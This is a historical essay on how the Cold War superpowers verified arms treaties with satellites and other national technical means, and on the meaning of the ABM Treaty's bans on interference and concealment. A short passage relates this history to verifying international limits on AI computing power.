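# National technical means and the ban on interfering with them: how Cold War treaties were checked from outside, and what carries over to AI computing power

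## What did the superpowers need to check, and why from the outside?

National technical means of verification (NTM) are the satellites, radars and listening stations that one state uses to watch another's weapons from outside its territory to check a treaty. The phrase entered diplomacy in May 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defenses against missiles, and an interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side. Under both agreements, each government checked the other without sending inspectors, using equipment it had built for espionage, and promised not to interfere with the other's equipment.

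### The weapons, and the case for limits

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based rocket with a range of more than 5,500 kilometers. It takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union. By the late 1960s, most ICBMs stood in silos, which are reinforced underground shafts. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is launched from a tube in the hull of a submarine, which is very hard to find once it is at sea. Heavy bombers take hours to cover the same distances, and their crews can turn back. Arms controllers call the silo, tube or vehicle that fires a missile its launcher.

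Two newer technologies made these forces harder to predict. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radars, interceptor missiles and their launchers to destroy incoming warheads in flight. Multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) are several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target. A government that expected to face interceptors had a reason to add warheads, and MIRVs let it do so without building more missiles. A missile with several warheads could also destroy several silos, which gave both sides more reason to fear a first strike.

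The Soviet Union began a concerted buildup of its strategic forces, especially its ICBMs, after 1962, according to the US Defense Department's OSD Historical Office. President Lyndon Johnson told Soviet leaders in late 1966 that he wanted limits, but only China's first thermonuclear explosion, in June 1967, persuaded Premier Aleksey Kosygin to meet him at Glassboro, New Jersey, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) notes that both governments had meanwhile come to regard missile defenses, known as ABM systems, as expensive and of limited use. The US Senate nearly voted to cut off funding, and the Soviet Union sharply curtailed its own program in the late 1960s.

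Formal talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969. By then, according to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, the United States was developing MIRVs for its Minuteman ICBMs, and its intelligence experts assumed that the Soviet Union was doing the same. Neither side was willing to give up much. According to Podvig and Woolf, some of the treaties simply ratified forces that both governments would probably have chosen anyway, and the two sides hoped to gain predictability. To get it, each side had to know what forces the other had.

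### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting information on the other side's forces, and verification means judging from that information whether the other side is keeping the treaty. Monitoring might produce a satellite photograph of ten new excavations in a forest. Somebody must then decide whether the excavations are silos, whether the treaty limits silos of that kind, whether the total now exceeds the limit and, if it does, whether the excess matters. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes this evaluation as essentially political, because the data almost always leave some ambiguity and political leaders have to decide how much they can accept.

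The treaties set up no international agency to gather data or settle disputes, so the United States and the Soviet Union each judged the other's compliance. Neither expected to catch every violation. The Congressional Research Service describes the American standard as confidence in detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. Missing one extra silo for a while would lead only to a diplomatic quarrel, while missing two hundred would be dangerous. Satellites suited this standard because they are much better at detecting a large construction program than a small one.

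### The dispute over inspectors

During years of talks on banning nuclear tests, the two governments had failed to agree on visits by inspectors, a more obvious way to check a treaty. Distant instruments can detect an explosion in the air, in space or under water. But an underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and the seismologists of the time could not always tell them apart. A ban on all tests therefore seemed to need inspectors who could travel to the site of a suspicious tremor.

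In 1958 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and proposed a worldwide network of about 160 to 170 manned land posts and ten ships, with on-site inspection for doubtful cases. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* describes how this agreement soon weakened. American researchers calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity might weaken its seismic signal a hundredfold or more, which cast doubt on the whole network. Soviet delegates dismissed this as an attempt to prevent a treaty. The two sides also disagreed about who would run the system. The United States wanted a single neutral administrator, while the Soviet Union wanted a council of three that could act only unanimously.

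What came to stand for all these differences was the number of inspections that each country would have to admit every year. The National Academies, Time's *Test Ban Chronology* and President John F. Kennedy's correspondence with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, give these figures:

| Date | US demand per year | Soviet offer per year |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| April 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
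| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | 7 | none |

Part of the gap came from a misunderstanding. Khrushchev thought that Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, had offered two to four inspections. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. He also offered to accept any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on the way to a site. Khrushchev answered that he thought inspection was generally unnecessary and would consent to two or three a year only to reach an agreement.

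Some participants saw five inspections as the natural compromise, but neither leader apparently felt secure enough at home to propose it. Agreeing on five might not have been enough, because the two sides still disagreed about how an inspection would proceed. They also disagreed about automatic seismic stations. Moscow offered to host three, and Washington wanted eight to ten. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, points out that no technical expert had derived either side's number of inspections, three or seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept.

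The Soviets repeatedly objected that inspections would be used for espionage. In November 1961 Moscow claimed that the West wanted them only to send in "NATO spies", and on July 2, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of three inspections on the same ground. The charge had substance, though it was also convenient for Moscow. A closed country benefits when its enemy doesn't know where its bases and defenses are. According to the CIA's (1995) documentary history of its first photographic satellites, pictures of Soviet air-defense sites helped the Strategic Air Command choose routes in and out for its bombers.

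The treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in August 1963 banned all nuclear tests except those underground. It contained no special verification provisions, because each side could watch for the forbidden explosions from a distance. American Vela satellites, for example, looked for the flash. The American and Soviet SALT negotiators later made the same choice, limiting what each side could check without entering the other's territory. Satellites revealed far more about a country as a whole than inspectors would have, but they were tolerable because they needed nobody's permission, both countries already had them, and both would have kept flying them with or without a treaty.

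### Cameras in orbit and antennas on the border

Until May 1960, American photographs of the Soviet interior came from the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that Soviet radar had tracked since its first flight over the country. That month Soviet forces shot one down, and the overflights ended. After 110 days, an aircraft near Hawaii caught a falling capsule of film from a CORONA satellite. The mission covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 flights together, and interpreters found 64 airfields and 26 new anti-aircraft missile sites in its pictures.

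The United States used CORONA satellites for wide searches. Their ground resolution, a measure of the smallest thing an interpreter could make out, improved from about 40 feet with the first camera to 5 feet by 1967. The pictures showed buildings, aircraft, submarines and missile sites but left many technical details unclear. GAMBIT, which first flew in 1963, took close-up photographs of a small number of places that CORONA had located. Analysts could use these to help estimate a missile's range or a bomber's load. HEXAGON, in service from 1971, combined CORONA's coverage with GAMBIT's sharpness. The Nixon administration had canceled it in spring 1969 to save money, but reversed the decision after a CIA official, Roland Inlow, showed that the American proposals for SALT all relied on its search photography.

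These satellites used film, which had to come back to earth before anyone could look at it. HEXAGON carried four capsules and returned about one a week. Analysts received a series of still pictures, some spoiled by cloud, and no camera could see through a silo lid or count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. Anything that moved between pictures was also hard to track. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the American spy satellites, planned four HEXAGON and four GAMBIT missions a year and calculated that SALT might in the worst case require six of each. The additional HEXAGON flights would have photographed built-up areas twice every six months to look for ABM launchers on vehicles.

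Analysts learned more about what a missile could do from its test flights. A missile under test radios measurements of its performance to engineers on the ground, and anyone with an antenna in the right place can record this telemetry. American ground stations around the edge of the Soviet Union recorded it, and ships and aircraft covered the last part of flights to the Kamchatka Peninsula and the Pacific. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, analysts used the recordings to determine a missile's performance, while radars tracked its path and helped them estimate its size and shape. In 1969 the NRO had only a rudimentary ability to collect telemetry from orbit, though a more capable satellite, RHYOLITE, was in preparation. Analysts could not use telemetry to assess a missile that never flew or to count the missiles in silos.

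A ban on MIRV tests posed another problem. In late 1969 Colonel Lew Allen reported that the NRO had tried and failed to define one that the United States could verify without hampering its own satellites. A missile with MIRVs releases several objects in space, but American satellites also released film capsules, and none of weight, air drag or time of release reliably distinguished a warhead from a capsule. The Space Review also cites an NRO officer who wanted the office's representative to "temper the optimism" of the people preparing the talks, because he thought they expected too much of the satellites.

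### Trusting an absence

Large construction sites were easier to detect. A 1968 US intelligence report stated: "No new ICBM complexes have been established in the USSR during the past year." According to the CIA history, analysts could be so unequivocal because they were confident that CORONA would have photographed any new complex.

Failing to find something is good evidence that it isn't there only if the search would very probably have found it. The search for Soviet ICBM complexes met that standard. The complexes were large, fixed and slow to build. Interpreters knew what to look for because CORONA had photographed all the Soviet launching complexes for missiles of medium range and above. They also had some idea where to look. Much of an August 1960 list of priority targets was made up of stretches of railway that analysts thought most likely to be connected with ICBM deployment. Each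 new mission then covered the ground again and ruled out some suspected sites.

Repeated surveys can greatly reduce the chance of missing a new complex. Suppose, for illustration, that a single complete survey of the country had a one in five chance of missing one. Four independent surveys would all miss it with a probability of 0.2⁴, or about one in 600. The calculation fails if the misses have a common cause, such as camouflage, because whatever hides a silo from one camera is likely to hide it from the next. Confidence that no new complex existed therefore depended partly on Soviet behavior, which is why the 1972 agreements also restricted deliberate concealment.

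The 1968 sentence covered only missile complexes, not the missiles in them. CIA's *Evaluations of Soviet Surface-to-Surface Missile Deployment 23rd Revision*, another American report from the years of the buildup, likewise recorded no new complexes beyond the 25 already known, but it listed additional silos under construction at existing ones. Because the Soviet force could grow a great deal without any new complexes, negotiators needed a count of launchers to limit it.

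### Why the question has returned

Proposals to limit AI development also need a way to check compliance, and compute, the computing power used for AI, is the most straightforward thing to monitor. One can measure it by the number of arithmetic operations performed (floating-point operations, or FLOP) or by the number of AI chips, which are processors designed to perform many such operations in parallel. Developers install these chips by the thousand in data centers, buildings with large power supplies, cooling and fast internal networks. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model; inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The essay in War on the Rocks uses as its test case an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute and allow it to be monitored. Data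 centers and their power sources are fairly easy to see, but the same chips can be used for permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis or military programs, and a photograph of the roof does not show how they are being used.

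## How did spy satellites become an accepted way to check a treaty?

When CORONA returned its first film in August 1960, Soviet officials regarded photography from orbit as illegal espionage. Moscow stopped objecting in 1963 without announcing a change of policy, and in 1972 it signed a treaty that depended on such photography. The SALT negotiators had to turn Moscow's unspoken tolerance into a written promise at a time when the American government would not publicly admit to having spy satellites.

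### "Space espionage"

Soviet objections to overhead photography began with aircraft. In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed his Open Skies plan, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would let each other's planes photograph their territory. Moscow refused, and in 1960 it shot down an American U-2 spy plane. According to *Technology and politics*, part of a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Soviet officials saw no difference in principle between a camera in an airplane and one in orbit.

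Harris's *Breakout*, a secret report that the Rand Corporation drafted for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in about 1976, traces the legal argument to an October 1960 article by a Soviet writer, G. Zhukov. Zhukov relied on the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, whose Article 36 lets a state forbid cameras aboard aircraft over its territory. He saw no ground for claiming that spying from a satellite was any more lawful than spying from an aircraft. American officials preferred to compare outer space with the high seas, where any country's ships may sail. The Soviet comparison with airspace had a physical problem, because the atmosphere turns with the ground beneath it and outer space does not. The region of space above a country therefore keeps changing, which makes it hard to say exactly what a government would own.

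The United States had expected the protests. According to SIPRI, the government advertised the benefits of surveying the earth's resources and climate from space. It also began work on an anti-satellite weapon, partly to deter Soviet attacks by threatening to retaliate in kind. In 1961 the Kennedy administration forbade officials to discuss the satellites in public. Richelson (2007), in *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance*, explains that Kennedy feared the Soviets would be tempted to attack a satellite, as they had shot down the U-2, especially if the United States acknowledged what it was doing. Some of his advisers disagreed, arguing that a secret program would be easier to portray as illicit.

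In 1960 the Soviet Union had no working photographic satellite. Its first successful one flew in 1962, and Richelson notes that the loud Soviet protests faded once such satellites were in service. At the United Nations, Soviet diplomats had pushed hard for the legal principles for outer space to ban space espionage. In December 1963 they accepted a General Assembly resolution that contained no such ban and required only that states explore and use space in accordance with international law.

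By then Khrushchev had apparently recommended satellites himself. In July 1963, according to Perry (1977), in *The Faces of Verification*, he suggested to the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, that satellites should check a test ban instead of inspectors. Perry took the story from a book that relied on a 1964 American speech, so it would be weak evidence by itself. But Harris cites a similar remark Khrushchev reportedly made that month to C. L. Sulzberger of the New York Times.

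Moscow never officially explained why it dropped its objection. SIPRI finds the new position illogical in one respect, since satellites were in many ways as good as aircraft at photographing the country, and American planners used the pictures to choose targets for nuclear weapons. It thinks the most likely explanation is that Soviet leaders had realized how much their own satellites could tell them about the United States and other countries. Both governments were also trying to reduce tension after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. American silence probably helped, because Soviet officials who wanted to tolerate the satellites would have had a harder time arguing for it if an American president had been boasting about his pictures of Soviet bases. Satellites were also difficult to stop, since a government has to attack the camera physically or go to great lengths to camouflage whatever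 it is photographing.

### Doing without inspectors

Soviet tolerance of spy satellites did little for arms control while the United States still wanted on-site inspections. It had accepted the 1963 test ban without them, but Perry notes that some form of on-site inspection remained official American policy until 1970. By 1965, however, some arms control officials believed that the United States could verify limits on the number and kinds of missile launchers without visiting them. In October 1967 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, publicly suggested relying on "our own unilateral capability", and from July 1968 the United States was privately prepared to do so.

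In 1970 the Soviet Union rejected any further discussion of inspection, which left national means as the only option. It also told the Americans that it would distinguish permissible "national means" from "espionage", but nobody put the distinction into treaty language. The Soviets said informally that the U-2 flights had been espionage, but Perry points out that they never made clear whether they objected to an aircraft flying through their airspace or to the detail in its photographs. The American delegation did not inquire too closely. If the Soviets objected to the detail, they could later decide that a satellite's photographs were detailed enough to count as espionage too.

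The best American satellite pictures had a resolution of about half a foot, while US intelligence estimated that the best Soviet ones had a resolution of three feet. Harris asked whether Moscow, if it discovered this gap, would still call the American satellites observers or would now call them spies. Harris also asked whether the answer depended on intent. The 1972 agreements contain no answer to either question.

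### Where the phrase came from

Perry traces the wording to the talks on banning atmospheric nuclear tests. The phrase "existing means of detection" entered those talks in 1961 and, he says, became "national technical means" in the test ban treaty of 1963. In *National Blindness & National Technical Means* (2010), Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist who co-founded the Stimson Center in Washington, instead names the ABM Treaty of 1972 as the first agreement to contain "national technical means", though he did not know who had coined the phrase. SIPRI also gives 1972.

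The treaty texts show that Krepon and SIPRI are right. The test ban, reproduced in full in the Centre for International Law's *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963), has five articles. The first contains the ban, and the other four cover amendments, signature and ratification, withdrawal, and the languages of the official text. None of them concerns verification or uses the phrase "national technical means". Perry may have been thinking of how the parties checked the ban in practice, which was with their own instruments. The phrase does appear in all three paragraphs of Article XII of the ABM Treaty, and Article V of the Interim Agreement repeats those paragraphs almost word for word.

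Documents quoted in The Space Review suggest that the wording became fixed between January 1971 and March 1972. In the spring of 1969 American officials were discussing "national means of verification", and an account of the talks from January 1971 still refers to "national means". By March 1972 the joint draft of the treaty had "national technical means". Perry says that the Soviets added "technical", although he cites no document. They would have had a good reason to, since "national means" alone might include human spies.

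Krepon calls "national technical means" a polite way of saying "spy satellites". The phrase also let the two sides avoid listing what they used. SIPRI quotes an American explanation that an incomplete list would have cast doubt on any system left off it, while a complete one would have revealed systems the United States did not want to discuss. American negotiators usually gave another reason for not defining the phrase. Some of the listening posts that recorded Soviet missile tests were in third countries. The Soviets would not accept those posts as legitimate, and the Americans would not accept a definition that excluded them.

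### Bargaining over the promise

The third round of SALT ended in Helsinki on December 18, 1970. The following month, Major Harold Coyle, who followed the talks for the NRO, wrote that the two delegations had informally discussed verification by national means. He reported an implied understanding that neither side would interfere with the other's means, and another that neither would deliberately conceal things in ways that departed from its established building practices. He noted that the Soviets' position showed a wish to protect their own satellites. Nearly a year and a half before the treaty, the two sides therefore had an implied understanding on most of what would become Article XII.

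In October 1970 the Soviet Union carried out anti-satellite tests with three spacecraft, Cosmos 373, 374 and 375. In November a faulty rocket left a new American missile-warning satellite in the wrong orbit. Information about both events leaked, and French newspapers then reported that somebody had interfered with an American satellite. The NRO had no sign of interference with any of its own satellites, but the reports made NATO members worry that a SALT agreement might lack a specific clause against interference. The NRO was worried because an international body was discussing American satellites, and it asked the CIA to remind the State Department's representatives of the secrecy rules.

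When the clause was drafted, the difficulty shifted to the article's first paragraph, which said each side would use its national technical means "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". American lawyers could read that as describing what their satellites already did. But Zhukov had argued in 1960 that spying from orbit violated international law, and Moscow had never formally withdrawn the argument. The United States therefore planned to put an interpretive statement on the record that the article would "not require changes from current operating practices and procedures" in the use of these means. The Soviet delegation had agreed to say nothing in response.

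On February 2, 1972, the Soviets changed their position. If the Americans introduced their statement, the Soviets would now reply that Article XII was adequate and needed no interpretation. This mattered because the United States could later have argued that Soviet silence meant acceptance. A reply would have put on record that the Soviets had declined to endorse the American interpretation.

American agencies disagreed about what to do next. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted both sides to agree on a statement that current practices were legal. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted a formal statement for the record. The State Department, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency preferred to make no formal statement. The Space Review does not give their reasons, but an obvious one is that asking the Soviets to confirm that the satellites were legal would have implied that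 they might not be, and invited a refusal. Coyle recorded the opposite fear, that without a statement the Soviets might one day challenge the satellites or the listening posts in third countries.

The third paragraph of Article XII, which prohibits deliberate concealment, adds that neither side need change its existing methods of construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul. This protected the current practices of missile builders, but the article has no similar provision for the current practices of satellite operators. The protection for builders had been part of the informal understanding since 1970. It applied to both countries but was more useful to the Soviet Union, which had more to hide.

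### Whether the satellites were good enough

The NRO still worried that the negotiators expected too much of its satellites. In February 1971 Coyle complained of the "patent optimism" about verification in other agencies' drafts. He added that those agencies had been speaking for the NRO about its capabilities. The NRO asked to become a formal consultant to the working group that studied verification for the White House, so that it could correct such drafts before they became policy.

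The NRO was partly worried about having enough film and flights. In April 1972 it delivered a computer simulation of satellite missions through 1975. Assuming that launch rates would not rise, the simulation showed that coverage of targets unrelated to the treaties might suffer in some circumstances. The office had feared it would need additional missions, but it ended up flying fewer. It launched three HEXAGONs a year in 1972 and 1973, two a year in 1974 and 1975, and one a year after that, while GAMBIT flights fell from four in 1972 to two in 1975. The Space Review concludes that the existing satellites were capable enough to verify the treaty without extra flights, which would mean the optimists had been right about counting large objects.

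Satellites were less reliable for judging what a weapon could do. Since the 1960s some American defense technologists had feared that the Soviet SA-5, an anti-aircraft missile, could be upgraded to intercept ballistic missiles. CIA analysts thought this made little sense, and during the talks in June 1970 a Soviet official confirmed that an upgrade would mean replacing virtually every component. The United States was still worried enough in 1972 to issue a unilateral statement listing the tests it would regard as testing an anti-aircraft system "in an ABM mode". One was a test of such a system's radar together with an incoming warhead.

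In August 1972 Lew Allen, by then a major general in charge of the NRO's satellite development office, pointed out that publishing the list had told the Soviets that the United States intended to detect such tests. The United States now had to be able to do so. Photographs would be little help in identifying an ABM disguised as an anti-aircraft missile. Telemetry might also be unavailable, and the Americans would have no grounds for protest, because operational tests of anti-aircraft missiles often sent none. Allen also complained that the NRO had received little guidance on how the treaty should affect its planning.

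### An official secret

The treaty raised a different problem for the US government at home. Senators and voters would want to know how the government could tell whether the Soviets were cheating, but satellite reconnaissance was an official secret. The "fact of" question, as it was known in Washington, was whether to acknowledge that such reconnaissance existed, without giving any details.

In May 1969, NASA, the civilian space agency, proposed a way to check the treaty by satellite without either country having to disclose its secret satellites or how good they were. Its administrator, Thomas Paine, sent a top-secret paper to the secretaries of state and defense and the heads of the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He suggested an open satellite system used only to check compliance. If a secret satellite discovered a violation, Paine added, the government could base its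 accusation on evidence from the open system.

The government did not adopt Paine's plan. It would have been difficult to carry out anyway, since an open satellite good enough to prove violations would have shown the Soviets roughly what an American camera could see. But Paine was right that secrecy created a problem for verification, and Perry made the same point eight years later. To stop a violation, the United States must be prepared to reveal that it knows about it, which may also reveal how it found out. In one case described in The Space Review, a Soviet ABM radar near Moscow illuminated a low-flying American satellite that was collecting signals. This could have counted as interference, and the State Department wanted to protest. The NRO objected because a protest would have revealed to the Soviets that the satellite had recorded their radar.

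In 1972 American officials could discuss spy satellites freely only with people who had security clearances. That year Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, opened a classified museum display of CORONA equipment and called the photographic satellite "the primary means of verification for SALT". On June 8 Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, proposed telling the public about the satellites. He wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that they were already widely known and that acknowledging them would make it credible that the United States could verify the agreements without inspectors. Two of Kissinger's aides, Helmut Sonnenfeldt and Phil Odeen, advised against it, and within days Kissinger decided to keep the satellites officially secret.

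The question came up again in 1974, 1976 and 1977, with the same result. CIA director William Colby complained in 1974 that officials asked about verification had to either break the security rules or seem evasive. Some Soviet experts were less constrained. Harris notes that in September 1974 G. A. Trofimenko wrote, in the journal of a Soviet institute for the study of the United States, that national means of verification meant primarily satellites.

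The need to win support for a second treaty, SALT II, finally changed American policy. According to an official memorandum on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Secretary of State Cyrus Vance proposed in May 1978 to declassify, in a low-key way, the fact that the United States used spy satellites, in preparation for the ratification debate. Warnke, who now ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, supported him. Vance's deputy, Warren Christopher, wrote that the public "want SALT but worry about Soviet cheating". Some officials argued at first that the government would also have to release photographs to persuade anybody, but officials could not agree on this. Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, objected to the timing because a former CIA employee was about to stand trial in connection with the sale of a spy satellite's manual to Soviet intelligence.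 Carter approved the disclosure on September 21.

President Carter publicly acknowledged on October 1, 1978, that the United States took photographs from spy satellites. He did so at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, in what the CIA's *Reactions to the President's Acknowledgment of the Fact of Satellite Photoreconnaissance* (1978) describes as a speech on space policy. Officials had prepared answers to 31 possible questions from the press and public. The disclosure was narrow. The National Reconnaissance Office's internal memorandum *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance* (1978) reminded staff that their office's existence was still secret. The United States did not acknowledge until 1996 that it also collected signals from space.

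Opponents had predicted that acknowledging the satellites would cause trouble abroad, but none came. The CIA had, however, correctly predicted that the acknowledgment would not relieve public concern about SALT; according to Richelson's summary of the agency's November memorandum, it did not. Knowing that the satellites existed did not show voters whether they would catch a violation.

### Permission or recognition?

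The chronology suggests that Article XII recorded an existing tolerance of spy satellites rather than making them legitimate. The Soviet Union had stopped objecting to them nine years before the treaty, and American satellites had operated unhindered since. In 1970 the Soviet delegation was already thinking about the safety of its own satellites. The treaty also had little effect on what intelligence the United States collected. Coyle observed in October 1972 that American intelligence would keep concentrating on threats to the country, whether or not a treaty covered them.

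Harris rejected both readings and argued that Moscow had never accepted spying from space. The 1963 United Nations resolution and Article XII both required states to follow international law, which, according to Zhukov, prohibited espionage from orbit. The Soviets could therefore have agreed to both documents without giving up anything. Harris also reported the best objection to his argument, that a long and uniform practice among states can itself become law. By his count, reconnaissance satellites had been flying for about fourteen years, and nobody had stopped them. He answered that the Soviets had never consented to a custom of espionage.

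Harris's case is weaker than it looks. Zhukov wrote before the Soviet Union had any photographic satellites, and he relied on a convention about aircraft. A government that has photographed its rival from orbit for a decade cannot easily claim that the practice is illegal. Harris was also asking how the Soviets might justify attacking a satellite if they wanted to. That is a reasonable question for a military planner, but a possible justification is little evidence that they would want to attack. SIPRI considered such an attack extremely unlikely in peacetime, whatever legal reservations either government held.

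Still, the treaty added a legal commitment to Moscow's tolerance of spy satellites. Before 1972 Moscow could have changed its mind without breaking its word, but afterward, interfering with a satellite that was lawfully checking the treaty would have violated it. The NATO governments that worried about a missing clause in 1971 evidently thought this mattered.

For years the Soviets had left American satellites alone whatever they photographed, but the treaty protected them only as a means of verification. A Soviet legal writer argued in 1979 that it was unlawful to use a satellite to gather intelligence for purposes other than monitoring a treaty. A later Soviet writer conceded that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which opened space to all countries, did not restrict observation satellites, but added that no international legal document directly approved their use for monitoring.

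## What exactly do the bans on interference and concealment forbid?

The promise not to interfere with satellites is part of a text about a hundred words long, Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty. In plain words, its three paragraphs provide that:

1. each side checks compliance with its own national technical means, in a manner consistent with international law;
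2. neither side interferes with the other's means while they operate in accordance with paragraph 1;
3. neither side uses deliberate concealment that impedes this checking, although neither has to change its current practices for constructing, assembling, converting or overhauling weapons.

Article V of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) applies the same three paragraphs to the freeze on missile launchers. SIPRI finds it surprising that the arms agreements of the 1970s define terms like ABM radar and new type of ICBM in meticulous detail, but never define the means of verification on which everything else depends. The 1972 texts don't define "interfere" either, so readers have to work out what the words cover from the rest of the treaties and from what each government said about them.

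### Which equipment the promise protects

Under paragraph 1, each side is to use the means "at its disposal". A government therefore need not build a satellite or share its pictures, and it may use equipment that the other side has never heard of. SIPRI sees an advantage in leaving the means undefined, because the parties could adopt new technology without another negotiation.

Paragraph 1 also limits the protection in paragraph 2, which covers only means "operating in accordance with paragraph 1". A satellite or antenna is therefore protected only if it is helping to check compliance and its owner is using it lawfully.

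The requirement about purpose is hard to apply because the same camera can photograph a silo and, minutes later, an airfield that no treaty limits. Soviet lawyers later claimed that the second picture was unlawful. But nobody could stop the camera from photographing the airfield without also stopping it from photographing the silo, so in practice a satellite that did some treaty work had a good claim to protection for everything it did. The claim was weaker for a satellite that did no treaty work. The American missile-warning satellite that went into the wrong orbit in November 1970 was, according to The Space Review, of very limited use for monitoring treaties. If the Soviet Union had disabled a satellite like that after 1972, the United States could have protested on other grounds but would have struggled to show a breach of Article XII.

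Monitoring is protected from interference only if it is lawful. This excludes a spy plane over Soviet territory, which needs permission to be there, but includes a ship on the high seas that records the signals of a missile test. The status of American listening posts in third countries remained in dispute. SIPRI points out that the Soviet Union never accepted these posts and so could consider itself free to interfere with them.

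American negotiators had wanted to put on record that paragraph 1 would not require changes in how either side currently operated its equipment, but the Soviets had refused to let the statement go unanswered. The State Department (1972) nevertheless used almost the same words to explain Article XII in a report to President Nixon on June 10, 1972, which recommended that he submit the agreements to Congress. Congress thus had an official American reading of the article that the Soviet Union had not agreed to.

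The same report describes one case where the parties did identify something as a national technical means. They agreed not to build phased-array radars above a certain power, because such radars might form the base of a nationwide missile defense. They exempted radars used to track objects in space or to serve as national technical means of verification. The protected equipment therefore included at least some large ground radars, as well as the satellites that neither government would name.

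### What counts as interference

The State Department's report gives only one example of what paragraph 2 forbids: interfering with an orbiting satellite used to check compliance with the treaty. Destroying such a satellite is plainly a breach, but other cases are harder to judge.

**Blinding.** A strong beam of light aimed at a satellite's camera can stop it from taking pictures, temporarily or permanently. Article XII doesn't require physical damage, so deliberately blinding a camera is interference in the ordinary sense of the word. It is harder to decide how much light, or how strong a radio beam, is too much. Governments routinely track satellites with radar, and the exception for space-tracking radars shows that the parties expected this to continue. A beam that merely touches a satellite therefore can't be a breach by itself, which is one reason the Soviet radar near Moscow that illuminated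 an American signals satellite was a doubtful case. *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, discusses what a fuller ban on interference in space would need. Unlike Article XII, such a ban would have to define both the forbidden acts and the equipment for committing them, and probably also address illumination and how closely one spacecraft may approach another.

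**Jamming.** A transmitter can drown out the signals an antenna is meant to record, which is much easier than disabling a camera in orbit. If the antenna is on a satellite that helps to check a treaty, jamming it should count as interference. SIPRI cites an American interpretation that extends the acceptance of photographic satellites to every "passive sensor" in space, meaning any instrument that only receives. But the treaty does not mention sensors, and a government that regarded the interception of its signals as espionage could deny that the antenna was protected.

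The wording of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* makes it fairly clear that a government could build an anti-satellite weapon, and test it on a target of its own, without breaking its promise in Article XII not to "interfere". When the negotiators wanted to stop a weapon before anyone could use it, they used broader language. In Article V, each side promises not to "develop, test, or deploy" missile defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. Both sides did build anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet program continued with interruptions until a moratorium on testing in 1983. SIPRI judged that the American weapon under development in the mid-1980s had no plausible use except against Soviet reconnaissance and surveillance satellites.

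Koplow (2014), in *An Inference about Interference*, argues that some of these tests would be illegal after all. A weapon that smashes its target leaves a cloud of debris in orbit. He argues that space is now so crowded that the fragments would sooner or later interfere with a satellite checking a treaty, so the test would violate any treaty with a non-interference clause. He expects most readers to find this surprising.

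The argument depends on whether interference has to be intended. The word "intentional" does not appear in paragraph 2, which supports Koplow. But the State Department described the article in 1972 as prohibiting intentional interference, and the treaty lists "unintended interference" separately, as a matter for the two sides to discuss. The country that conducts the test also cannot know which satellite its debris will hit, if any. Debris likely to damage somebody's satellite would be a good reason to complain, but the test is hard to call a clear breach of the 1972 text.

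The officials who ran the American satellites did not rely on the clause to protect them. According to The Space Review, the 1976 study "Survivability Enhancement Action Plan" acknowledged that the National Reconnaissance Office had assumed both sides regarded reconnaissance satellites as off limits, and that it could no longer do so. The NRO (1976) wrote in the study's introduction that it had long worried about an "ever increasing range of operational Soviet threats". The study's cover used a drawing from "The Space Networks of Espionage", an article that two officers of the Soviet air defense forces had published in a popular Soviet magazine in July 1970. Moscow had tolerated the satellites for seven years when the article appeared, but its officers could still publicly describe them as tools of espionage.

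### What a state may still hide

Paragraph 3 allows most military secrecy. It bans only deliberate measures that impede observation by national technical means and make it harder to check something the treaty limits. A government may close a city to foreigners, lock up its blueprints and refuse to answer questions, because none of this hides an object from a satellite. It may also put a tent over a new tank, because the agreements do not limit tanks, but it may not spread a camouflage net over a new missile silo.

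Some ordinary military practices are harder to classify. In August 1972 Major General Lew Allen of the NRO wrote that the Soviets were increasingly using techniques to avoid detection by satellite. One of his examples, according to The Space Review, was their success in controlling emissions from Square Pair, the radar of the SA-5 anti-aircraft missile. Any air force has reasons to keep a radar off when an enemy might be listening. But the ABM Treaty forbade either side to give anti-aircraft systems the ability to intercept ballistic missiles, and the radar's signals were among the best evidence of what it could do. Whether switching it off was deliberate concealment depends on the operators' reasons, which satellites cannot observe.

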